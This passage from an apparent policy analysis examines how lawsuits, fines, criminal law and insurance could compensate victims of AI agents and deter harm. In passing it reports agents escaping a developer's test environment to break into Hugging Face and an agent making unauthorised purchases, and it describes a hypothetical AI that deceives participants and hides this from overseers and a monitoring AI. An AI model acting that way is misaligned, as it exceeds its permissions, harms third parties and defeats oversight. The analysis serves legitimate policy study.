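The directive limits who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. The hospital patient could recover, but the gym customer and the tenant whose rent an agent took twice could not, unless national law offered them another route. The research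 prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside the directive, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

A victim also cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Each member state has to write it into national law by the same date, 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants would have to rely on the old product liability law, which judges can interpret in line with the new rules only to a limited extent, or sue their own government for the delay.

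A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. Businesses could have relied on the directive, as could victims of discrimination or purely economic loss where national law compensated them. But claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, which is often the hardest part. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

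The intrusions of 2026 revived the argument. In October, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law. Speaking to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, he said neither people nor European businesses had full protection when large companies ran experiments that could cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the existing AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may be enough for supervision, but its fines go to public authorities and it gives victims no right to damages.

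### Blaming the machine

Some companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. His loss was purely economic, like the gym customer's, but he was the airline's own customer and had relied on its advice, which is one of the recognised exceptions.

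In June 2026 a German court went further and held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This reasoning could help people who have no contract with Google and never used the summary that harmed them. For example, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario because a summary falsely called him a sex offender, but the German ruling does not bind courts there.

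California has enacted a similar rule. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, so in a Californian version of the gym case, Anthropic could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the gym's software was to blame.

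### American bills

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. Calo thinks courts will not adopt this kind of strict liability by themselves. Under strict liability, the hospital patient would not have to argue about how Anthropic trained its model, but she would still have to prove that the agent caused the delay and that the delay made her illness worse.

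A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A claimant would still have to argue about what was reasonable, but the bill would establish that developers have a duty to limit those skills, which is currently uncertain. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and nobody would be liable under existing law.

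Other proposals address liability when several companies are behind one agent. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost. It would also void contracts in which a leading developer shifts its liability to other businesses.

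Joint liability is better for victims because it protects them when one of the companies is bankrupt or abroad, but a company with a small share of the blame may have to pay the other companies' shares. In comments to the NTIA, Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools, said that its customers decide how to use them.

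### Cost and delay

Even when claimants win, much of the money spent on litigation does not reach them. It goes mostly to lawyers on both sides and insurers' overheads. In *Costs and Compensation Paid in Tort Litigation* (1986), James Kakalik and Nicholas Pace of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated that injured people kept about 46% of what American tort litigation cost in 1985, or about 43% for claims other than car accidents. The US Chamber of Commerce put the claimants' share at 53% of $443 billion in *Tort Costs in America* (2022). The Chamber campaigns for limits on lawsuits and has a reason to make them look wasteful, but RAND's estimate of the claimants' share is even lower.

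Medical malpractice is probably the closest guide to serious AI cases, because both depend on experts who disagree about what a careful professional would have done. Studdert, Mello and colleagues reviewed 1,452 closed malpractice claims in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). The average claim closed five years after the injury, and every dollar of compensation came with 54 cents of legal and administrative costs.

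AI cases could take longer while the basic questions remain open. Settlements are quicker but leave those questions unanswered. Garcia's son died in February 2024, she sued that October, and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, which is fairly fast for a wrongful death claim. But the terms are confidential and no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, so the next family has to argue the point again. Axios counts a dozen pending lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harms from ChatGPT.

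Small claims have the opposite problem, because few people bring them. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would earn $600 from the tenant's $1,800, which would not pay for a day's work. Small-claims courts help when the facts are simple, as they were for Moffatt, who still waited more than a year after his flight for a decision. Class actions let one firm sue for thousands of people at once. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is gridlocked. Class actions work best when many people suffer the same loss from the same fault, but agents may harm each victim slightly differently.

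### Verdict

Lawsuits compensate victims best when they have a serious physical injury, know that an AI system was involved and can identify a solvent company to sue. Even then, payment may take years, and much of the money goes to people other than the victim. Lawsuits work poorly for small, purely economic or unnoticed losses, which AI agents are likely to cause in large numbers.

Lawsuits that compensate victims are partly effective as a deterrent. Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security, but a company has little to fear from harms nobody sues over. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, are one way to make up for that missing deterrence.

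Correction is at most a side effect of these lawsuits, since a company can pay damages without changing its system. In the gym case, the step most likely to prevent a repeat was telling the software company about the security flaw, which Andrew had his agent do by email.

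## Damages, fines and prosecutions as deterrents

A company that expects to pay for a harm has a financial reason to prevent it. In economists' simple model of this incentive, a developer takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability the developer expects it to avoid.

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent with a 10% chance of causing another business a $100 million loss. For $4 million, the developer could add safeguards that cut the chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. A developer that always had to pay for the harm would add the safeguards, because they cost less than the $8 million of expected harm they would prevent.

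But many victims never notice the harm, cannot prove their case or give up. If only one case in four ends in payment, the safeguards reduce the developer's expected liability from $2.5 million to $500,000. That $2 million saving is less than the safeguards cost, so the developer skips them. The safeguards would make financial sense only if the developer had at least an even chance of having to pay.

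### Multiplying the damages

One solution is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape paying. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell recommended dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. If that chance were one in four, a court would award $400 million for a $100 million harm, and $300 million of the award would be punitive damages. The safeguards would then save the developer the full $8 million.

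This corrects the incentive but doesn't compensate every victim. If four businesses each lose $100 million, one receives $400 million and three receive nothing. Several American states take a share of punitive awards for public funds, which shrinks the windfall but doesn't help the other three businesses unless the state passes the money on to them.

On Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the multiplier should depend on how easily the wrongdoer could have escaped liability, not on how badly it behaved. They saw little case for punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill because nobody could have missed it. The agent that takes a tenant's rent twice could escape liability much more easily, because the tenant may blame the bank and is unlikely to sue over $1,800.

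The same reasoning supports leniency for companies that report their own incidents, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A developer that hides the harm has a one-in-four chance of paying $400 million, an expected cost of $100 million, so it would do better to report the harm if it could then pay $95 million. This would ease the worry that lawsuits like California's give developers a reason to look less closely at their logs. However, American juries mostly base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, and the law usually requires malice or recklessness.

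### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose a court can collect only $50 million from the developer. If the developer has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the safeguards save it just $1 million. Multiplying the damages does not help, because the developer cannot pay even the original $100 million. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Evidence from pollution suggests that companies take less care when the law limits what they can lose. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection through the ruling with other subsidiaries. They found that the ruling raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. An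 AI company could likewise limit its losses by putting its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

Some deployers will be even harder to collect from. Solum (2026), in *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, reports that the legal scholar Eric Alston points to those who use pseudonyms, have little money or are beyond the courts' reach. Alston also describes harms that arise when many agents interact, even though each agent is harmless by itself. In such cases even a rich victim with good lawyers may have nobody to sue. Alston proposes collecting penalties automatically from a bond posted in advance.

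### Strict liability and the amount of activity

After the developer in the example buys its safeguards, the agent still has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million loss, or $2 million in expected harm. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care does not have to pay for that harm, even if it can afford to, but under strict liability it does.

Suppose the developer expects to make $1 million from the release after paying for the safeguards. It will release the agent if the rule is negligence and hold it back if the rule is strict liability. Holding it back is better for society unless the agent benefits other people by more than $1 million.

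Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that liability for negligence affects how carefully people act, while strict liability also affects how much of an activity they do. This matters for AI because developers choose how many agents to run and for how long. A court can ask whether OpenAI secured its test environment properly, but is unlikely to ask whether it needed to run hundreds of agents there at once.

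Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability also rewards safety research. A developer that pays for every harm it causes gains from inventing better safeguards, whereas under negligence it need only follow established practice. The argument is strong for AI, where established practice is poor.

The main cost is insurance. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make people safer but still leave them worse off, if the cost of insuring against injury rose by more than the extra safety was worth. This warning applies best to a developer's customers, who would pay for its liability insurance through higher prices. Someone whose systems an AI agent breaks into would not pay those prices unless they were also a customer.

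### Weil's proposal for near misses

The judgment-proof problem is worst for catastrophes. An AI system that helped terrorists build a bioweapon could cause more harm than any developer could pay for, and the courts might not be working afterwards. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller case reveals a risk of catastrophe, the developer should have to pay for that risk.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive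 $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

The $2 billion covers the full risk only if every deployment that carries that risk leads to a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten does, Polinsky and Shavell's method would require damages of $20 billion. Weil accepts that his approach works badly when such warnings are unlikely, or when the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones.

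The Hugging Face intrusion is probably the closest real example. Agents got past their developer's controls and did limited damage, in a way that suggests more capable agents could do much worse. But Hugging Face has not sued, and courts normally award punitive damages only to a plaintiff who has won an underlying claim.

After the intrusions of 2026, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) called for three legal changes to hold companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a Berkman Klein Center talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he presented a framework that combines strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities.

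### Objections to near-miss damages

Nobody knows how to measure a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If one side's experts put it at 0.02% and the other's at 2%, the punitive damages in Weil's example could be $200 million or $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because the system would already have failed. He is right that regulators need estimates too, but theirs can often be rougher than a jury's, because a jury has to choose a number. For example, a regulator can require developers to keep test machines offline if this is worth the cost whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

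The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Weil's example has $2 billion in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of that amount.

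Courts can consider harm that the defendant might have caused, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside the case. Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples, but notes that some precedents support them. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would still apply. A legislature might do better to turn the charge into a fine, which would probably face a looser limit.

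Critics of expanded liability also worry about over-deterrence. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, compares today's liability advocates with earlier tort reformers. He grants that both had a point and that today's advocates sincerely want a "race to the top" on safety. But when someone uses a model to make a medical discovery, for example, its developer receives only part of the value. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that developers who met standards set by government-authorised private bodies be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

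Over-deterrence has happened in other industries. Around 1990, people with faulty jaw implants sued the large companies that had supplied the materials, and some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patenting of medical implants then fell sharply compared with other medical technologies. AI has a similar supply chain, because thousands of smaller companies build products on a few developers' models.

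Weil would rather subsidise beneficial AI through grants, tax credits and prizes than let developers avoid paying for harm. This is better in principle, but governments would have to decide which uses deserve the money, and they may be no better at estimating benefits than juries are at estimating risks.

Competition can also outweigh the threat of liability. In the worked example, the safeguards cost only $4 million. If they also delayed a release at a cost of 1% of annual revenue, a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose another $200 million, and an $8 million saving in expected liability would hardly matter. Liability works better when every competitor faces it, but foreign competitors may not. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts this is feasible. Several Republican senators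 cited competition with China at a hearing on rogue agents in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Evidence on whether liability deters

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare patients and states under different liability rules. American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families can. When a base hospital closes, soldiers move to civilian hospitals, where they can sue too. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups and found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5% with no measurable harm to patients, so liability had changed how doctors treated patients without clearly making them safer.

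Other studies do find effects on safety. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable harm to hospital patients gradually rose in those states compared with states that had not changed their rules.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Frakes and Anupam Jena found no such decline after damage caps. But they also found that care seemed to improve in states where courts began judging doctors by a more demanding standard.

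The weak effects in medicine roughly match what the economic model predicts. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) found from 1984 New York hospital records that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had sued. If the developer had a 2% chance of having to pay, the $4 million safeguards would save it only $160,000. Doctors' insurance also pays most claims, often without raising the premium of the doctor at fault.

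The evidence on driving is mixed. In the 1970s, some American states introduced no-fault insurance, which pays injured drivers through their own insurers and limits their right to sue each other. If liability makes people drive more carefully, road deaths in those states should have risen. Elisabeth Landes estimated in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents* (1982) that they rose by 2% to 15%, with larger increases in the states that restricted lawsuits most.

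*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, used data from every state between 1970 and 1998 and also found an increase in deaths, of no more than about 10%. But *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States* (2001), by David Loughran of RAND, found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

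AI developers may respond to liability more than drivers do. A careless driver could be hurt in the crash he causes, while a developer whose agent harms a stranger may lose nothing unless somebody makes it pay. Developers also have lawyers and accountants who can work out the expected cost of liability. The pollution study is probably the closest parallel, because it concerns companies deciding how much to invest in safety. But a factory can measure its emissions and buy equipment to reduce them, whereas a developer may not know what its next model will do or how to stop it.

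All of these studies also examined changes to well-established law. Frakes and Jena's result suggests that in a field with few agreed standards, courts could influence developers more by spelling out what careful testing requires than by awarding larger damages. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on one study of hospitals.

### Fines

A regulator can impose a fine even if no victim sues, and can base it on the company's size instead of the victim's loss. The EU AI Act has the largest fines of this kind. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover.

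| Breach | Maximum fine | Fines available from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as some kinds of social scoring | €35 million or 7% | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | The date each duty takes effect |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | 2 August 2025 |

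The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, in many cases to December 2027.

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. Suppose the $4 million safeguards made a breach eight percentage points less likely, and the Commission punished one breach in four. At the maximum fine, the safeguards would save the company $12 million on average, so it would buy them. At a quarter of the maximum, they would save only $3 million, so it would not. The smaller fine may be more realistic. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion under the EU's data protection law. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue, a quarter of the 4% maximum.

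These fines apply only to broken rules, so a developer that follows the rules pays no fine however much damage its model does. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered much of the testing that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

American proposals would impose smaller fines. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would fine leading developers up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. On the same assumptions, one such fine would give the developer reason to spend only up to $400,000 on the safeguards. Developers would probably worry more about the shutdown orders the bill would allow.

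### Criminal law and the problem of intent

Prison can deter people whom damages and fines cannot. People with no money can still lose their freedom, and executives whose companies can pay their fines would still have to serve their own prison sentences.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing in September that reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like "a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the substitution changes the legal position, because software cannot form criminal intent in law as an employee can. American law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do at work, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

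The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue charges for these intrusions under the law as it stands.

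Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they were capable of it. This is a good argument that later companies were reckless, meaning that they knowingly took an unjustified risk. It is weaker under the hacking law, which punishes people for recklessly damaging a computer only if they accessed it intentionally. A developer can know that its agents may break into something without knowing that they are breaking into a particular company.

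Two older cases offer prosecutors some help. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a civil claim under the hacking law proceed after a remote software update allegedly damaged a car's system. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update on purpose. OpenAI gave its agents hacking tasks but meant them to stay inside a test environment, and no court has decided whether assigning such tasks is enough for a conviction.

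Agents could also commit crimes through people who do not know they are involved. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes agents that hire workers through online job platforms and give each one a small, apparently innocent task. If the user had asked for something legal, perhaps nobody involved would have criminal intent. Krook would create strict liability offences for users who take commonly known risks and for developers whose systems cause public harm, and would keep intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards.

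### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law to address cases where intent is missing. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the act would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make operators liable if they knew that their AI agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or should have known that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives could go to jail.

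A "should have known" test amounts to negligence, which criminal law seldom punishes, though under the Clean Water Act, for example, negligent pollution can bring up to a year in prison. Leading developers test their models for hacking skills and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about those skills. Most trials would therefore be decided by whether the safeguards were reasonable, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a developer fell short of a standard nobody has written down. Before the hearing, Hawley had described the bill as aimed at reckless design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness would be harder to prove, but requiring it would be fairer to engineers who made an honest mistake.

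Ohm sees a place for criminal law but expects more from civil law. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat intrusions by agents as unfair or deceptive practices, and that state courts could adapt tort law. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he also recommended letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability when such an attack kills or seriously injures someone. Strict liability would not help Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury, but the right to sue might help if Congress extended it to businesses.

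Congress may find it easier to agree on narrower crimes. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, according to his office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. A developer can test for specific behaviour like this before release, but testing for every way an agent might break into a computer is much harder.

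### Liability instead of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely mostly on existing law for deterrence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that this would be more effective than new rules, Eastland reported. Trump has gone further and said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In September, he had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding".

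Weil agrees that liability should come before detailed regulation. He argues that developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and that no regulator can write rules that guarantee safety when nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems safe. But he thinks existing law is too weak. He wants legislatures to settle the liability rules early, because expected liability shapes companies' decisions, while actual awards may come years too late.

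The administration's approach leaves companies unsure what to expect. The president wants prosecutors to step in, but a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit would not use the main hacking law. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still unclear whether the law requires developers to stop their models from helping to cause harm. A developer deciding whether to spend $4 million on safeguards would have to guess how likely it is to have to pay, and how much.

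### Verdict

These penalties compensate few victims. Punitive damages can give one victim far more than they lost while others receive nothing, and fines usually go to the state. Criminal courts can order restitution, but only after a conviction.

Damages, fines and prosecutions deter best when the company can pay, the harm is likely to come to light and the rules are clear enough for the company to plan by. American law on AI agents is not yet that clear. The EU's turnover-based fines are large enough to influence big developers if regulators use them. No existing penalty deals well with catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer.

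Correction depends on how the company responds. A developer that fears a penalty may fix its system, but it may also move the risk to a poorer subsidiary or keep fewer records.

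## Insurance, compensation funds and required capital

Three kinds of proposal would secure money for victims before any harm happens, in case the responsible company cannot pay the damages it owes. A government could require AI companies to buy liability insurance, charge them a levy for a fund that pays victims without proof of fault, or require each company to hold capital or post a bond.

| | Compulsory insurance | No-fault fund | Capital or bond |
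|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | The company, through premiums | The whole industry, through a levy | The company or its investors |
| What triggers payment | A judgment or settlement against the company | Proof that a covered harm happened | An unpaid judgment, or an event that the terms define |
| Who decides | The insurer, or a court in a dispute | The fund's administrators or a special tribunal | A court, a regulator or the bond's trustee |
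| Usual cap | The policy limit | A schedule of maximum payments | The amount set aside |

### Compulsory insurance

Car insurance is the familiar model for compulsory liability insurance. Massachusetts began requiring it of drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to impose a similar requirement on AI companies.

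Insurance enables a company to pay compensation but doesn't make it liable. A developer's insurer could still use any of the developer's defences against a claim by the tenant or the gym customer. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes combining compulsory insurance with strict liability for catastrophes. Victims could sue only the developer, which would stop developers and deployers from blaming each other. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability.

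### Funds that pay without proof of fault

The tenant who lost $1,800 would probably do better with a fund. Haykel (2025) argues for one in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Harms like this can happen even when nobody is grossly careless. Under a no-fault scheme, administrators would check only that the harm happened and that it fell into a covered category. Haykel suggests a pilot for financial agents' unauthorised transactions above a minimum size, which could include the tenant's loss.

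The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has worked roughly this way since it opened in 1988. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Claimants file against the government, and special masters at a federal court decide their cases. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. Claimants whose injuries match the table don't have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury, but other claimants do.

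The programme has paid out more than $4 billion, by Haykel's figures. In 1986 Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 and fixed the award for a death at the same amount. By 2025 inflation had removed about two-thirds of the value of both. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken about five and a half years on average. Malpractice lawsuits take about as long. The programme's average was that high partly because thousands of claims about autism had to wait for test cases.

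Many of the disputes were about what had caused the injury, which a no-fault rule doesn't settle. The tenant would have little trouble proving the cause, because a bank statement and the agent's log would show what happened. But the hospital patient who lost her place in the queue for a scan would face much the same argument over cause as a vaccine claimant. A fund therefore works best for small, well-recorded losses, which lawsuits handle badly.

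Vaccine makers face little risk from lawsuits. Claimants must first go through the federal compensation programme, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court barred lawsuits claiming that a manufacturer should have designed a vaccine more safely. The Food and Drug Administration must approve each vaccine before it goes on sale, but no agency does this for AI agents, so a fund that replaced lawsuits would leave developers with less reason to be careful.

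Haykel accepts that developers might spend less on safety if a fund paid for their mistakes. One of his answers is to copy the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. This seems the better model for AI because the tenant would be paid quickly, and the fund could pursue the software company over thousands of similar claims that victims would not take to court individually.

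### The nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a pool shared by the nuclear industry. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5% brings the money available, including the site's own insurance, to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more.

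The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the scheme's biggest test. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the last litigation did not end until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, roughly half of what the first layer could then provide, so the accident did not test the shared pool.

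A worse accident could exhaust it. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation, about four times the American limit. Some victims might also have to wait, because reactor owners pay their shares in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes.

In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, sketched an AI version with co-authors from other insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. It would have about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal layer above that, but notes that reactors are few, sit in known places and answer to one regulator. A faulty model, by contrast, could harm the customers of thousands of businesses at once, and someone would have to decide which losses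 counted as one catastrophe. Such definitions can be disputed for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss.

### Capital and bonds

Banks hold capital in case borrowers default, and a regulator could make AI developers hold capital in case their systems cause harm. A bond is more secure for victims because the company hands the money, or a guarantee of it, to a third party. Either way, the company loses its own money when it causes harm, so it has a strong incentive to be careful, up to the amount set aside.

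The drawback of a cash bond is that the money sits idle. At a 10% cost of capital, a $500 million bond costs $50 million a year even if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI could afford that, but most start-ups could not, so regulators may set the requirement too low. American rules require offshore oil operators to show that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million for a spill, but the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP about $65 billion.

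AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Because the investors would bear the loss, the bonds are closer to insurance than to capital. They could still deter, because investors would demand more interest from a developer they thought was reckless.

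A developer might also try to satisfy an insurance requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. Victims can collect only what the parent has put into the captive, and no outside insurer checks the parent's safety.

### How levies and caps change deterrence

Suppose a careful developer spends $4 million a year on safeguards, and its agents cause an average of $2 million of harm a year. A careless developer spends nothing on safeguards, and its agents cause an average of $10 million. If a fund charges each developer $6 million a year, the careful one pays $10 million in total, including safeguards, and the careless one pays $6 million. If each instead pays a premium equal to the harm its agents are expected to cause, the careful one pays $6 million in total and the careless one pays $10 million.

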